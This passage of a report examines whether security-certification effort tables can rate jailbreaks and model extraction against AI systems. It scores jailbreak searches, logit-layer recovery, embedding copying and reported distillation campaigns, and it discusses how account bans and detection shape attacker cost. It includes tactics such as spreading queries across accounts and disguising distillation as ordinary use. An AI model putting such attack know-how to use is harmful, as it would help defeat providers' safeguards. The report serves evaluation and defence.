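|---|---|---|
| People's time | about 3,700 hours | months of development, then little |
| Queries | over 300,000 chats | about 660,000 |
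| Money | about $185,000 | about $330, plus development |

The contest and the search differ by a factor of about 2 in queries and about 560 in money. Queries look like the more consistent measure, although a chat can contain several messages and the close match is partly a coincidence. The contestants averaged about 80 chats an hour. At that pace, an expert who worked for seven hours would hold fewer than 600 chats, about a thousandth of the number of queries the search used.

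Measuring effort in money lets an evaluator add wages, accounts and computing time together and compare the total with an attacker's budget, which is already in dollars. But the total depends heavily on what the evaluator includes. For example, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and an attacker who had to build one would pay more. The total also changes with prices. If queries become cheaper, so does a jailbreak, even though the safeguards are just as strong.

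Hours are the natural unit for measuring the effort of a novice who might give up, which is why the safety-case model needs them. But a number of hours means little without a description of the person who worked them, and a program's hours are not comparable to a person's.

Of queries, hours and money, queries are the steadiest measure of effort for a model that runs on the developer's servers. Wages and chip prices don't affect the query count, the developer can confirm it from its own records, and it shows how many chances the developer had to notice the attack. For a model with released weights, the developer has no such records, so hours and money are more informative.

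A query count needs a description of the attacker, since an expert may need hundreds of queries for an attack that takes a program hundreds of thousands. Certifiers avoid this problem by scoring expertise separately from time.

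## Whether a certification table can score a jailbreak

Certifiers already apply attack potential to fingerprint and face scanners, which behave much like a chatbot's safeguards. Many of these scanners learn from examples to decide whether a person matches a stored record, and a scanner may reject a fake finger once and accept it on the next try. Nobody can list every fake that would work, just as nobody can list every jailbreak.

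### How certifiers score a fake finger

In a presentation attack, someone holds a fake, such as a printed photo or a moulded finger, up to the sensor. The standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers the terms and tests for such attacks. *PAD on Smartphones* (Busch, 2014) quotes a draft that defines attack potential as the effort spent preparing and carrying out the attack, a definition borrowed from the Common Criteria. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (*Information security*, 2020) brings presentation attacks into Common Criteria evaluations and includes a clause on rating vulnerabilities and an annex of sample calculations.

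BIO-iTC, a Common Criteria working group on biometrics, drew on ISO's work to write its own table. The group's *SD BIO v1.1* applies to biometric readers that unlock phones and other devices.

| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; longer 8 | up to a day 0; up to a week 2; up to two weeks 4; up to a month 8; longer 16 |
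| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple experts 8 | layman 0; proficient 4; expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 8 | not scored |
| Access to the reader | easy 0; moderate 2; difficult 4 | easy 0; moderate 4; difficult 8 |
| Access to the victim's features | not scored | without notice 0; non-cooperative 2; cooperative 4 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 2; bespoke 4 | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 8 |

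If the easiest attack scores below 10, the reader gets no rating. A score of 10 means the reader resists a Basic attacker, 20 an Enhanced-Basic one, 30 a Moderate one and 40 a High one.

BIO-iTC changed the general table to score the two phases separately and give exploitation twice as many points as identification, so an attack that is hard to repeat scores higher than one that is hard to invent. It also scores access to the phone separately from access to a copy of the owner's features, because an attacker needs both. A face photo from the internet adds no points, while a detailed 3D scan that requires the owner's cooperation adds 4.

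An earlier guide, Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), kept the general table's points but counted them once for each phase, and it raised the minimum for any rating from 10 to 20. Specialists in the same technology have therefore used two sets of points and two sets of bands.

Certifiers also had to decide what counts as a successful attack when a fake works only some of the time. Under BIO-iTC's rules, the developer declares a maximum acceptance rate for fakes, and the reader fails if an evaluator can reliably exceed it. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that certifies login technology, records that in 2021 the group added certification levels with maximum rates of 15% and 7%. These may sound high, but a phone allows only a few tries. If it allowed five, and each were independent, a fake that worked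 7% of the time would open it with probability

$$1 - 0.93^5 \approx 30\%.$$

With 100 tries, the figure would be over 99.9%. A maximum rate therefore makes sense only with a limit on tries, which a chatbot may not have.

Two laboratories that choose their own fakes may reach different verdicts on the same reader, so BIO-iTC publishes a toolbox of fakes with instructions for making them. Evaluators must first try every item for the relevant type of reader, without changes. They then pick the most promising fakes and try to improve them at similar cost, for example by printing a vein pattern more clearly. Both stages together should take no more than a week.

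Evaluators who find a new kind of fake must report it to BIO-iTC and can use it against a product only after BIO-iTC adds it to the toolbox. This keeps the tests consistent, but it would be too slow for jailbreaks, where an evaluator may need a method that appeared online yesterday.

Small changes in points can also have large effects. BIO-iTC (2023) rescored a family of attacks that use curved fake fingerprints. It raised the points for access to the victim's features from 2 to 4, because making the mould requires the victim's cooperation. The total rose from 8 to 10, so a fingerprint reader that must resist only Basic attackers no longer has to withstand these attacks. The correction was reasonable, but it removed the whole family from the required test even though the attacks work as well as before.

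### What the factors mean for a jailbreak

Each of the five factors in the general table has a counterpart in attacks on a chatbot. The mapping below and the scores based on it are original to this report and have no official standing.

| Factor | No points | Some points | Many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | a day or less | a few weeks | several months |
| Expertise | pasting somebody else's jailbreak | adapting known jailbreaks | inventing new ones |
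| Knowledge of the safeguards | published papers and documents | details that outside testers receive in confidence | the classifiers' training data or the model's weights |
| Access | no effective limit on accounts or queries | a few accounts before bans take effect | at least 100 accounts |
| Equipment | a laptop, a graphics card or a free attacker model | a rented server | a large private cluster |

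Expertise is the easiest factor to apply to jailbreaks. In BIO-iTC's definitions, a layman can make a fake by a published method, a proficient attacker can adapt the method, and an expert can devise a new one. These levels describe skill with language models just as well. An evaluator would have to score subject knowledge separately, because someone who can jailbreak a model may not be able to tell whether its answers about chemistry are correct.

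The knowledge factor will rarely add much to a jailbreak's score, because an attacker can learn a lot about safeguards by sending requests and seeing which ones the model refuses. UK AISI's automated search needed only to know whether the system had blocked each query.

Accounts can stand in for smartcard samples when scoring access, since a ban uses up an account much as a failed attack can destroy a card. In the general table, fewer than ten samples count as easy access and 100 or more as difficult. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can open many accounts with a program, whereas each card is a physical object.

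Equipment will usually score low as well. ENISA lists a high-end graphics card as standard equipment. Anyone with a credit card can rent powerful computers, and BIO-iTC tells evaluators to treat equipment that an attacker can rent as specialised, not bespoke. An attacker model that anyone can download would also count as standard.

### Three jailbreaks scored with the general table

The table has scores for three attacks. In the first, a layman pastes a public jailbreak template into a model with weak safeguards. In the second, an expert finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, as in UK AISI's test, using public knowledge, a laptop and fewer than ten accounts. The third is UK AISI's automated search, which took months to develop. The table has two scores for this search, both assuming up to three months of development. One is with UK AISI's exemption from bans, and the other is with bans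 that force the attacker to use more than 100 accounts.

| Factor | Public template | Expert, seven hours | Automated search, no bans | Automated search, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 7 | 16 | 26 |
| Levels the model could still meet | none | none | AVA_VAN.1 to .3 | AVA_VAN.1 to .5 |

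ENISA lets laboratories score purpose-built software either as equipment or by the time and expertise that went into it. The score already counts the time spent developing the search, so the search gets no points for equipment.

The seven-hour jailbreak scores 7 points, 3 below the minimum for certifying any resistance. Almost all of those points come from the expert's skill, because an attack that takes less than a day scores nothing for time. UK AISI's 40-fold increase therefore adds no points for time, and the improvement can raise the score only through the expertise needed to invent a new attack.

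The total would reach 10 only if the expert needed more than two weeks, since two weeks would give 9. It would reach the 25 points for AVA_VAN.5 only if the same expert needed more than six months.

Smaller changes could also let the model pass. If the expert had relied on confidential details from the developer, restricted knowledge would add 3 points and bring the total to 10. Bans that forced the expert to use ten or more accounts would have the same effect, because moderate access is worth 4 points instead of 1. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the testers had inside information and whether the developer had switched off bans for them. Both are realistic possibilities, since UK AISI often works with developers.

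The automated search's score also depends heavily on access, since bans alone move it from the Moderate band to Beyond High. But if both the search and the seven-hour jailbreak worked on the same model, a certifier would use the lower score, 7, and the model would get no rating.

### What happens when the method spreads

Scoring identification and exploitation separately lets an evaluator assess how much effort the seven-hour jailbreak takes for the next person. Suppose the expert saves it as text that a layman can paste in within minutes. On the smartcard table, identification scores 7 points: 1 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for a computer. Exploitation scores 2 points, both for the computer. The total of 9 is well below the 16 needed for a rating.

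If the expert publishes the text, the next attacker doesn't have to discover anything. The identification score then falls to 1 point, which is for the computer, and the total falls to 3. The other tables give similar results.

| Table | Before publication | After publication | Minimum for any rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Smartcard | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 16 |
| Fingerprint guide, 2011 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
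| BIO-iTC | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 |

All four tables give no rating both before and after publication, so the choice of table does not change the verdict on this jailbreak. The score under BIO-iTC's table is the highest after publication because that table counts a limit on tries as an obstacle to exploitation. This score assumes that account bans have the same effect as a limit on tries.

The fingerprint guide warns that its own sample ratings fall once someone publishes the attack, since most of their points are for identification. A fingerprint attacker still has to copy each victim's finger. Every user of a hosted chatbot faces the same safeguards, so a universal jailbreak is more like a key shared by every card, for which ENISA awards no exploitation points. If evaluators applied the same rule to the jailbreak, it would score 7 on the smartcard table before publication and 1 after.

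The effect of publishing the automated search depends on what its inventors release. If they release only the program, a proficient person might run it within a week. On the general table that would score 1 for time and 3 for expertise, plus 10 for access if the developer enforces bans. The total of 14, mostly from bans, would still be enough for AVA_VAN.3. If the inventors instead released a jailbreak that the program had found, nobody would need to run the search on that model, so the bans that the search triggers would no longer protect it.

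The smartcard table gives a stranger result for the search. Under ENISA's limits, an attack that takes 2,000 or more samples to identify is impractical, so it cannot lower the rating. Suppose the system blocks 330,000 of the search's queries, and each account counts as a sample. If the developer bans each account after 100 blocked queries, the attacker needs 3,300 accounts, and the model would get a High rating against this attack. If the developer bans each account after 200, the attacker needs 1,650, and the attack scores 16, the bottom of the Basic band. Without bans, it scores 13, and the model gets no rating. ENISA set these limits for cards that an attacker has to obtain physically, and they make little sense for accounts that may cost a few dollars each.

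### What the points leave out

A certification table describes the work of one attacker or team, while thousands of people may try to jailbreak a popular chatbot at once. Suppose a jailbreak takes a proficient person 1,000 hours to find on average. At 40 hours a week, one person needs 25 weeks, which scores 17 points for time. Expertise adds 3, and the total of 20 means the model would count as resisting a Moderate attacker. If 500 such people search at once, and their chances are independent and constant, the first success comes after two hours on average. The time points disappear, but the expertise points stay at 3 because several proficient people still count as proficient. With a total of 3, the model would not count as resisting any attacker.

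Counting the hours of everyone who tries to jailbreak the model would restore the points, but it would overstate how hard the attack is. Someone who copies a jailbreak that others found for fun doesn't have to put in those hours or pay for them. An evaluator could estimate how many people will attack the model and score the time until the first of them succeeds. Card and phone certifiers rarely need to do this, because the attacker must have the device in hand.

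The tables can partly reflect bans through the number of accounts. They don't cover the developer's ability to notice a jailbreak and block it, which a card maker usually lacks once a card has been issued. An evaluator could adapt ENISA's rule about banks that block a lost card before an attack finishes, and discount a jailbreak if the developer reliably blocks such methods before an attacker can collect enough answers. This would require evidence of how quickly the developer responds after release, which a laboratory test cannot supply.

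A jailbroken model may give an incomplete or wrong answer, whereas a phone either opens or stays locked. An evaluator therefore has to choose what score counts as a successful jailbreak. If the threshold were half marks, for example, UK AISI's automated search against Sonnet 4.5 would count as a success only when it included basic prompting. The biometric standards could serve as a template, since they make the developer declare a maximum acceptance rate before testing. A chatbot's developer might similarly declare the largest share of the unprotected model's helpfulness that a jailbreak may recover.

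The tables also give the same score to a jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer and one that works on a whole subject, if both take the same effort. Severity scales measure this breadth on a separate axis. A certifier would more naturally fix the attacker's goal first, such as getting useful answers to at least 75% of a list of requests, and score only attacks that achieve it. Evaluators could then publish separate scores for narrow and universal jailbreaks.

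### Existing attempts

Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from a French AI association and the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, comes closest to the certification factors. Its "technical ease indicator" considers nearly the same five: time spent, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. An indicator of ease should, however, rise when an attack takes less effort. A separate indicator covers the impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability. Keeping the two apart helps because a single severity score can leave it unclear whether an attack is easy or harmful.

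The white paper describes its assessments as qualitative and organises them by type of attack, such as poisoning a model's training data. These assessments can help a company decide which attacks to learn about first, but a certifier needs a score for a particular attack on a particular product, because the same type of attack may take ten minutes on one model and seven hours on another.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a method that takes the product into account. A language model adapts a questionnaire to the system, and the system's owner completes it for one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The questions cover, for example, how easily that attacker could manipulate the model's inputs and how much harm a wrong output would cause. The owner answers those about safety and impact on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then combines the answers with a list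 of what each attack requires and success rates from published studies, and ranks the attacks by risk.

An owner who has never studied attacks on machine learning can use FRAME, which is an advantage over a certification laboratory. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analyses. But apart from the questionnaire, the process is automated, and nobody has to attack the system itself. FRAME relies instead on borrowed success rates, which Nasr and colleagues' results showed are a weak substitute for actual attacks. Agreement with experts shows only that FRAME reproduces their judgement, and the experts may be wrong about how much effort an attack takes.

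Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether scales for rating software flaws also work for attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks and model extraction. Three language models scored every attack on CVSS and three similar scales. Mansour Bahar and Wazan then averaged the scores and checked the reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks. They conclude that many of the scales' factors do not suit such attacks, especially factors with a fixed set of values.

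This is plausible for CVSS. Almost all attacks on chatbots happen over the internet, so a factor that separates remote attacks from physical ones has nearly the same value every time. But the scoring method may have caused part of the similarity. Averaging three opinions and rounding the result pulls scores toward the middle, and language models may give similar default answers about attacks they know little about.

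The researchers' own check leaves this open. They had the models score nine known software flaws and judged the results close to the official ones. On CVSS, the models matched the official values for seven of the nine. On SSVC, a scale that helps organisations decide how urgently to act, they matched all four values for only one. The models' training data may also have included the official scores, but it could not have included scores for attacks that nobody had yet scored.

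Mansour Bahar and Wazan also found that scales with more general factors distinguished the attacks better. This modestly supports certification factors, since time and expertise apply to almost any attack. But their study compared severity scales and didn't measure how much effort any of the attacks takes.

### The factors, the weights and the procedure

The certification table's factors apply to jailbreaks with small changes. Evaluators could use them to describe all three jailbreaks, including differences that a count of hours leaves out, such as whether an expert or a layman spent the afternoon. The access factor needs the most revision, because accounts, queries and bans affect an attacker in different ways.

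The tables' point weights do not suit jailbreaks. The general table scores every search of up to a day the same, and all the expert jailbreak times that UK AISI has published in hours or minutes fall within that range. It also gives 10 points to an attacker who needs 100 accounts, more than it gives to the expert who invents the attack. The smartcard table handles time better because it separates an hour from a day, but its limits on samples do not work when the samples are accounts.

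One repair would be to start the time scale at minutes and lower the bands until some models passed. That would help a developer track progress, but a model that an expert can break in a day could then be rated "Moderate" for resistance. Buyers might assume the rating meant the same thing as it does for a bank card. A scale for jailbreaks should have its own band names, or just use points.

The procedure is the most useful thing to copy. Biometric certifiers agree on a goal, make every laboratory try the same attacks, then give evaluators time to improve the best ones. They also publish corrections to wrong scores. They have extended this approach as attacks changed. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, and the draft ISO/IEC standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* includes a method for rating attacks that feed fake data into the system instead of showing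 a fake to the sensor.

A similar group for jailbreaks would have to update its toolbox much faster and let evaluators use new methods immediately. It would also have to set a separate minimum for exploitation. Otherwise, a model could get its rating because an expert spent months inventing a jailbreak, even if anyone can then paste it in.

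## Whether a certification table can score model extraction

Model extraction looks easier to score than a jailbreak. Copying a model by querying it usually takes a great many requests, which the company running the model counts and charges for. An evaluator who repeats the attack therefore learns what it cost, and that amount depends less on skill and luck than the hours an expert spends looking for a jailbreak do.

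It is hard to decide when model extraction has succeeded, because a copy can be better or worse. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two standards. A copy is accurate if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and it has high fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original for every input. How good the copy must be depends on the attacker's goal, which may be to recover exact parameters, copy the model's behaviour on one task, or train a rival model on its answers.

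### Recovering exact parameters

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If the internal list has $h$ numbers and the vocabulary has $l$ tokens, the scores for a prompt $p$ are

$$z(p) = W\,g(p),$$

where $g(p)$ is the internal list and $W$ is a table of $l \times h$ parameters. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same $h$ columns of $W$. Once an attacker has collected more than $h$ lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists reveals $h$, the model's width. The same lists also reveal $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

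OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers make tokens of their choice more likely, so Carlini and colleagues could work out four scores per query. Recovering the whole layer takes about $hl/4$ queries. For OpenAI's ada model, with a width $h$ of 1,024 and a vocabulary size $l$ of about 50,000, that is about 13 million queries.

| Recovered part | ada | babbage | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 |
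|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | $1 | $2 | $200 | $800 |
| Last layer, except for the transformation | $4 | $12 | $2,000 (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |
| All layers | no known attack | no known attack | no known attack | no known attack |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed the widths. The recovered layer of ada had a typical error of 0.0005 per parameter, compared with about 0.02 for random guesses on the public models the team also tested. The team did not extract the last layer of the gpt-3.5 models, to protect their weights.

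The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, a public model, it has 32,000 × 8,192 parameters, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities, for example, would force an attacker to use the team's best alternative method, which needs about 15 times as many queries per score (3.7 instead of 0.25). The provider can make this change without altering the model's parameters.

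These costs are unusually precise, but the general certification table has no row for them. An evaluator could count the cost of the queries as equipment, but under ENISA's price limits both the $4 attack and the $8,000 attack would be classed as using standard equipment, so they would get the same points.

### Copying behaviour on one task

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, which a search engine can use to find passages with similar meanings. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers copied commercial embedding models by training their own models on the outputs. They paid about $88 for outputs from OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and put the cost of the attack at under $300.

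Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a variant of BERT, a public model, and the researchers' copy also started from BERT. Anyone could guess the model's link to BERT from the component that splits text into tokens, which Cohere had published. Cohere had also released its model's outputs for several standard collections of text, so an attacker could get some training data for free.

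An attacker who starts from the right public model can therefore get a better copy for the same money. The certification table's knowledge factor gives no points for public information, however useful it is. Reporting only the query bill would miss this too, so an evaluator would also need to report which model the copy started from and how well that model did on the task.

### Training a rival model

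Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but leading US companies forbid competitors from distilling their models. Distillers especially want reasoning transcripts, the working that a model writes before its answer. Providers often hide or summarise these transcripts.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these requests, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

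The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in other languages. Google did not name any company, and attributed extraction attempts in general to private firms and researchers around the world.

Anthropic reported larger campaigns in September and accused seven Chinese developers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) used 273 accounts to collect reasoning transcripts in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. It also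 reports that Moonshot used 5,380 accounts over ten days to forward about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, and presented Claude's answers to them as its own.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign that had started in July. OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single group, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

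Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately respond to later accusations, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the US government's accusations groundless.

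Outsiders can confirm little of this. Anthropic says that metadata from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but nobody outside the companies has published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter. The accusers also have interests at stake, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

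The US government has backed the accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI name six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year, so at least that detail must be wrong. The accusation against Moonshot is the best supported, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all make it, though they may have shared evidence.

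The published figures also describe only the effort, not how much the rivals' models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

### Scoring Zhipu's campaign

Zhipu's campaign is a good one to score because Anthropic reports how many accounts, exchanges and days it involved. Scoring it with the general table gives three different results, depending on what the attacker has to obtain. These scores are unofficial, like the earlier jailbreak scores. They are based on the assumptions that an expert had to find a way to extract the hidden reasoning and that training a rival model takes up to three months on a large private cluster.

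| Factor | One reasoning transcript | The transcripts from 770,609 exchanges | A rival model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sum | 7 | 18 | 33 |
| Levels the model could still meet | none | AVA_VAN.1 to .3 | AVA_VAN.1 to .5 |

If the extraction method became public and a merely proficient person could use it, each sum would fall by 3 points, but the verdicts would stay the same. The choice of goal therefore matters more here than the attacker's skill.

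The 33 points in the last column would let Claude pass at the highest level against the kind of attack that, by Anthropic's account, several companies have carried out. The points for equipment and time are reasonable for an attacker who starts from nothing. But anyone who wants to build a rival to Claude probably already has a cluster and trained staff, so the extra effort is mostly in getting the transcripts. A developer worried about rivals should use the middle column.

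Hub France IA scores the same five kinds of effort from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy) and takes the average. Its access factor depends on whether the attacker needs special privileges, so a service open to the public gets the easiest score whether the attack takes one account or 273. Zhipu's campaign would average about 2.2, or medium, and making new accounts harder to open would not change the score. The certification table does include the number of accounts, but only up to 100.

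### Cost at a given fidelity

Evaluators could avoid a single verdict by stating what a copy of a given quality costs. Let $K$ again be the known successful attacks, $c(a)$ the cost of attack $a$, and $F(a)$ the fidelity of the copy it produces, now in the broad sense of how close the attacker gets to the goal. The cost at fidelity $\varphi$ is

$$C(\varphi) = \min_{a \in K,\ F(a) \ge \varphi} c(a).$$

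The cost can only stay the same or rise as $\varphi$ increases, because fewer attacks qualify.

Each goal needs its own measure of fidelity. For parameters, an evaluator can report which layers the attacker recovered and with what error, as in the results for ada. For one task, the evaluator can compare the copy's score with the original's. A rival model needs a different measure, because the rival could already do much of what the target does. If $s_0$ is the rival's score before distillation, $s_1$ its score afterwards and $s_T$ the target's score, a reasonable measure is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

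$$\varphi = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_T - s_0}.$$

Suppose the target scores 80% on a coding test and the rival starts at 50%. If the rival reaches 65% after training on $10,000 worth of answers, it has closed half the gap, so a fidelity of 50% costs $10,000. If it reaches 74% after training on $100,000 worth, it has closed 80% of the gap, so a fidelity of 80% costs $100,000. Dividing the rival's score by the target's would give 62.5% before the rival had bought any answers.

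An evaluator could produce such a curve by buying answers in increasing amounts and training the same public model on each batch. The results would depend on that starting model, as they did for Cohere, and on the test, and the training would make the evaluation expensive. But a developer could see whether a new defence had shifted the curve, which they can't tell from the number of exchanges in a campaign.

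### How access changes the cost

The cost of a given copy depends mostly on access, which the provider can change quickly. Anthropic did so in the summer and autumn of 2026. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic API accounts opened since 31 August cannot edit some of the earlier context when they use the newest models. Anthropic also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that Anthropic limits usage for persistent offenders and has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

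That charge can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt costs $p$ and the provider blocks a share $b$ of them. If blocked attempts are free, each success costs $p$. If the provider charges full price for them, each success costs

$$\frac{p}{1-b}.$$

When 99% of attempts are blocked, charging full price for every attempt makes each transcript 100 times as expensive. The real increase is probably smaller, because the attacker doesn't pay for an answer when a request is blocked.

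Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. No outsider has audited this figure, and it doesn't show how much more each transcript now costs. Anthropic would see the same drop if distillers moved to another provider, as some apparently did. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another developer's model. IBTimes UK cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models largely on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

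Anthropic also admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Distillers do experiment, and one developer sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. The reduction therefore reflects what distillers did when the defences were new, and a determined distiller might do better.

The certification table would not reflect most of these changes, because access reaches its maximum score of 10 points at 100 accounts. If new identity checks forced Zhipu to use 27,300 accounts instead of 273, its score would not change. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says the proxy networks that resell access to Claude control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a useful scale would have to go far beyond 100. Scoring the price of an account would also work better than scoring the number of accounts, since a distiller can pay a network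 that already has them.

### Whether extraction looks like ordinary use

A sceptic could object that a distiller asks questions and keeps the answers, as any paying customer does. If so, any defence that made extraction harder would also make ordinary use harder, and no number of requests would distinguish a distiller from an ordinary customer.

The number of requests per account is a poor guide. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent up to about 860 requests. Zhipu's accounts averaged about 280 a day, and the accounts through which Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests averaged fewer than six. Many ordinary users send more than six a day, and the requests Moonshot forwarded did come from ordinary users. A distiller can also avoid querying the model at all. unwire.hk reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data suppliers.

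Anthropic answers that it can recognize a campaign by its pattern, even when each prompt looks harmless. It looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also links accounts by shared payment methods and matching timing. This should work well against a company that sends prompts in bulk, but less well against one that forwards its customers' varied questions.

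Hidden reasoning is easier to protect, because few customers need the full transcript and a request for it stands out. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That could still mean up to 100,000 in every 100 million, but the rate is low enough for a provider to make extraction much harder than ordinary use.

A provider mostly can't set a higher threshold for ordinary answers, as the sceptic says, but an effort rating doesn't require one. If the provider can't tell distillers from customers, distillers pay what customers pay. At an assumed five cents per exchange, Zhipu's 770,609 exchanges would cost about $39,000, and the 151 million that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would cost about $7.6 million. Distillers can pay less by sharing subscriptions, which the US agencies say they do, or by using stolen payment details. An evaluator should therefore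 use the grey-market price rather than the provider's list price.

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Google says its defences can degrade the performance of models trained on Gemini's outputs, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This blocks no one, but it makes it harder to train a copy of a given fidelity. The agencies note that distillers already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would pay full price for worse answers and might never find out.

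## Whether a rating survives the next release

Within weeks, Anthropic changed how hard it was to copy Claude by changing who could use the service and how, so any extraction score from summer 2026 was out of date by autumn. The difficulty of jailbreaking also changes whenever developers release a model or retrain a classifier. Certifiers have long had rules for products that change after testing, but they wrote them for products that change slowly.

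### How certifiers handle change

The European Union certifies products under the Common Criteria through a scheme called EUCC. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires a manufacturer that advertises a certified product to sell exactly what the laboratory tested. A certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. For example, sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists a smart tachograph certificate that runs from 31 March 2025 to 31 March 2030 and names two versions, 2.0.1 G and 2.0.1 H.

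What happens after a change depends on whether the product or only the attacks have changed.

| What has changed | Procedure | Who checks what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product, in a minor way | maintenance | the certification body checks the developer's own analysis of the change | the certificate stays and the certifier adds a report |
| The product, in a major way | re-evaluation | a laboratory repeats the affected work and reuses the rest | a new certificate if the product passes |
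| Only the attacks | re-assessment | the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis | the certifier confirms, extends, narrows or withdraws the certificate |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, which amended the scheme in December 2025, classifies a change as major if it "may adversely impact the assurance". Its examples include changing a product to fix an exploitable flaw. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

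Maintenance is the cheapest procedure, but it doesn't keep the rating up to date. The Common Criteria Development Board's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) warns that maintenance covers only the effect of changes to the product and provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. A product could go through maintenance every year and still have a rating based on five-year-old attacks.

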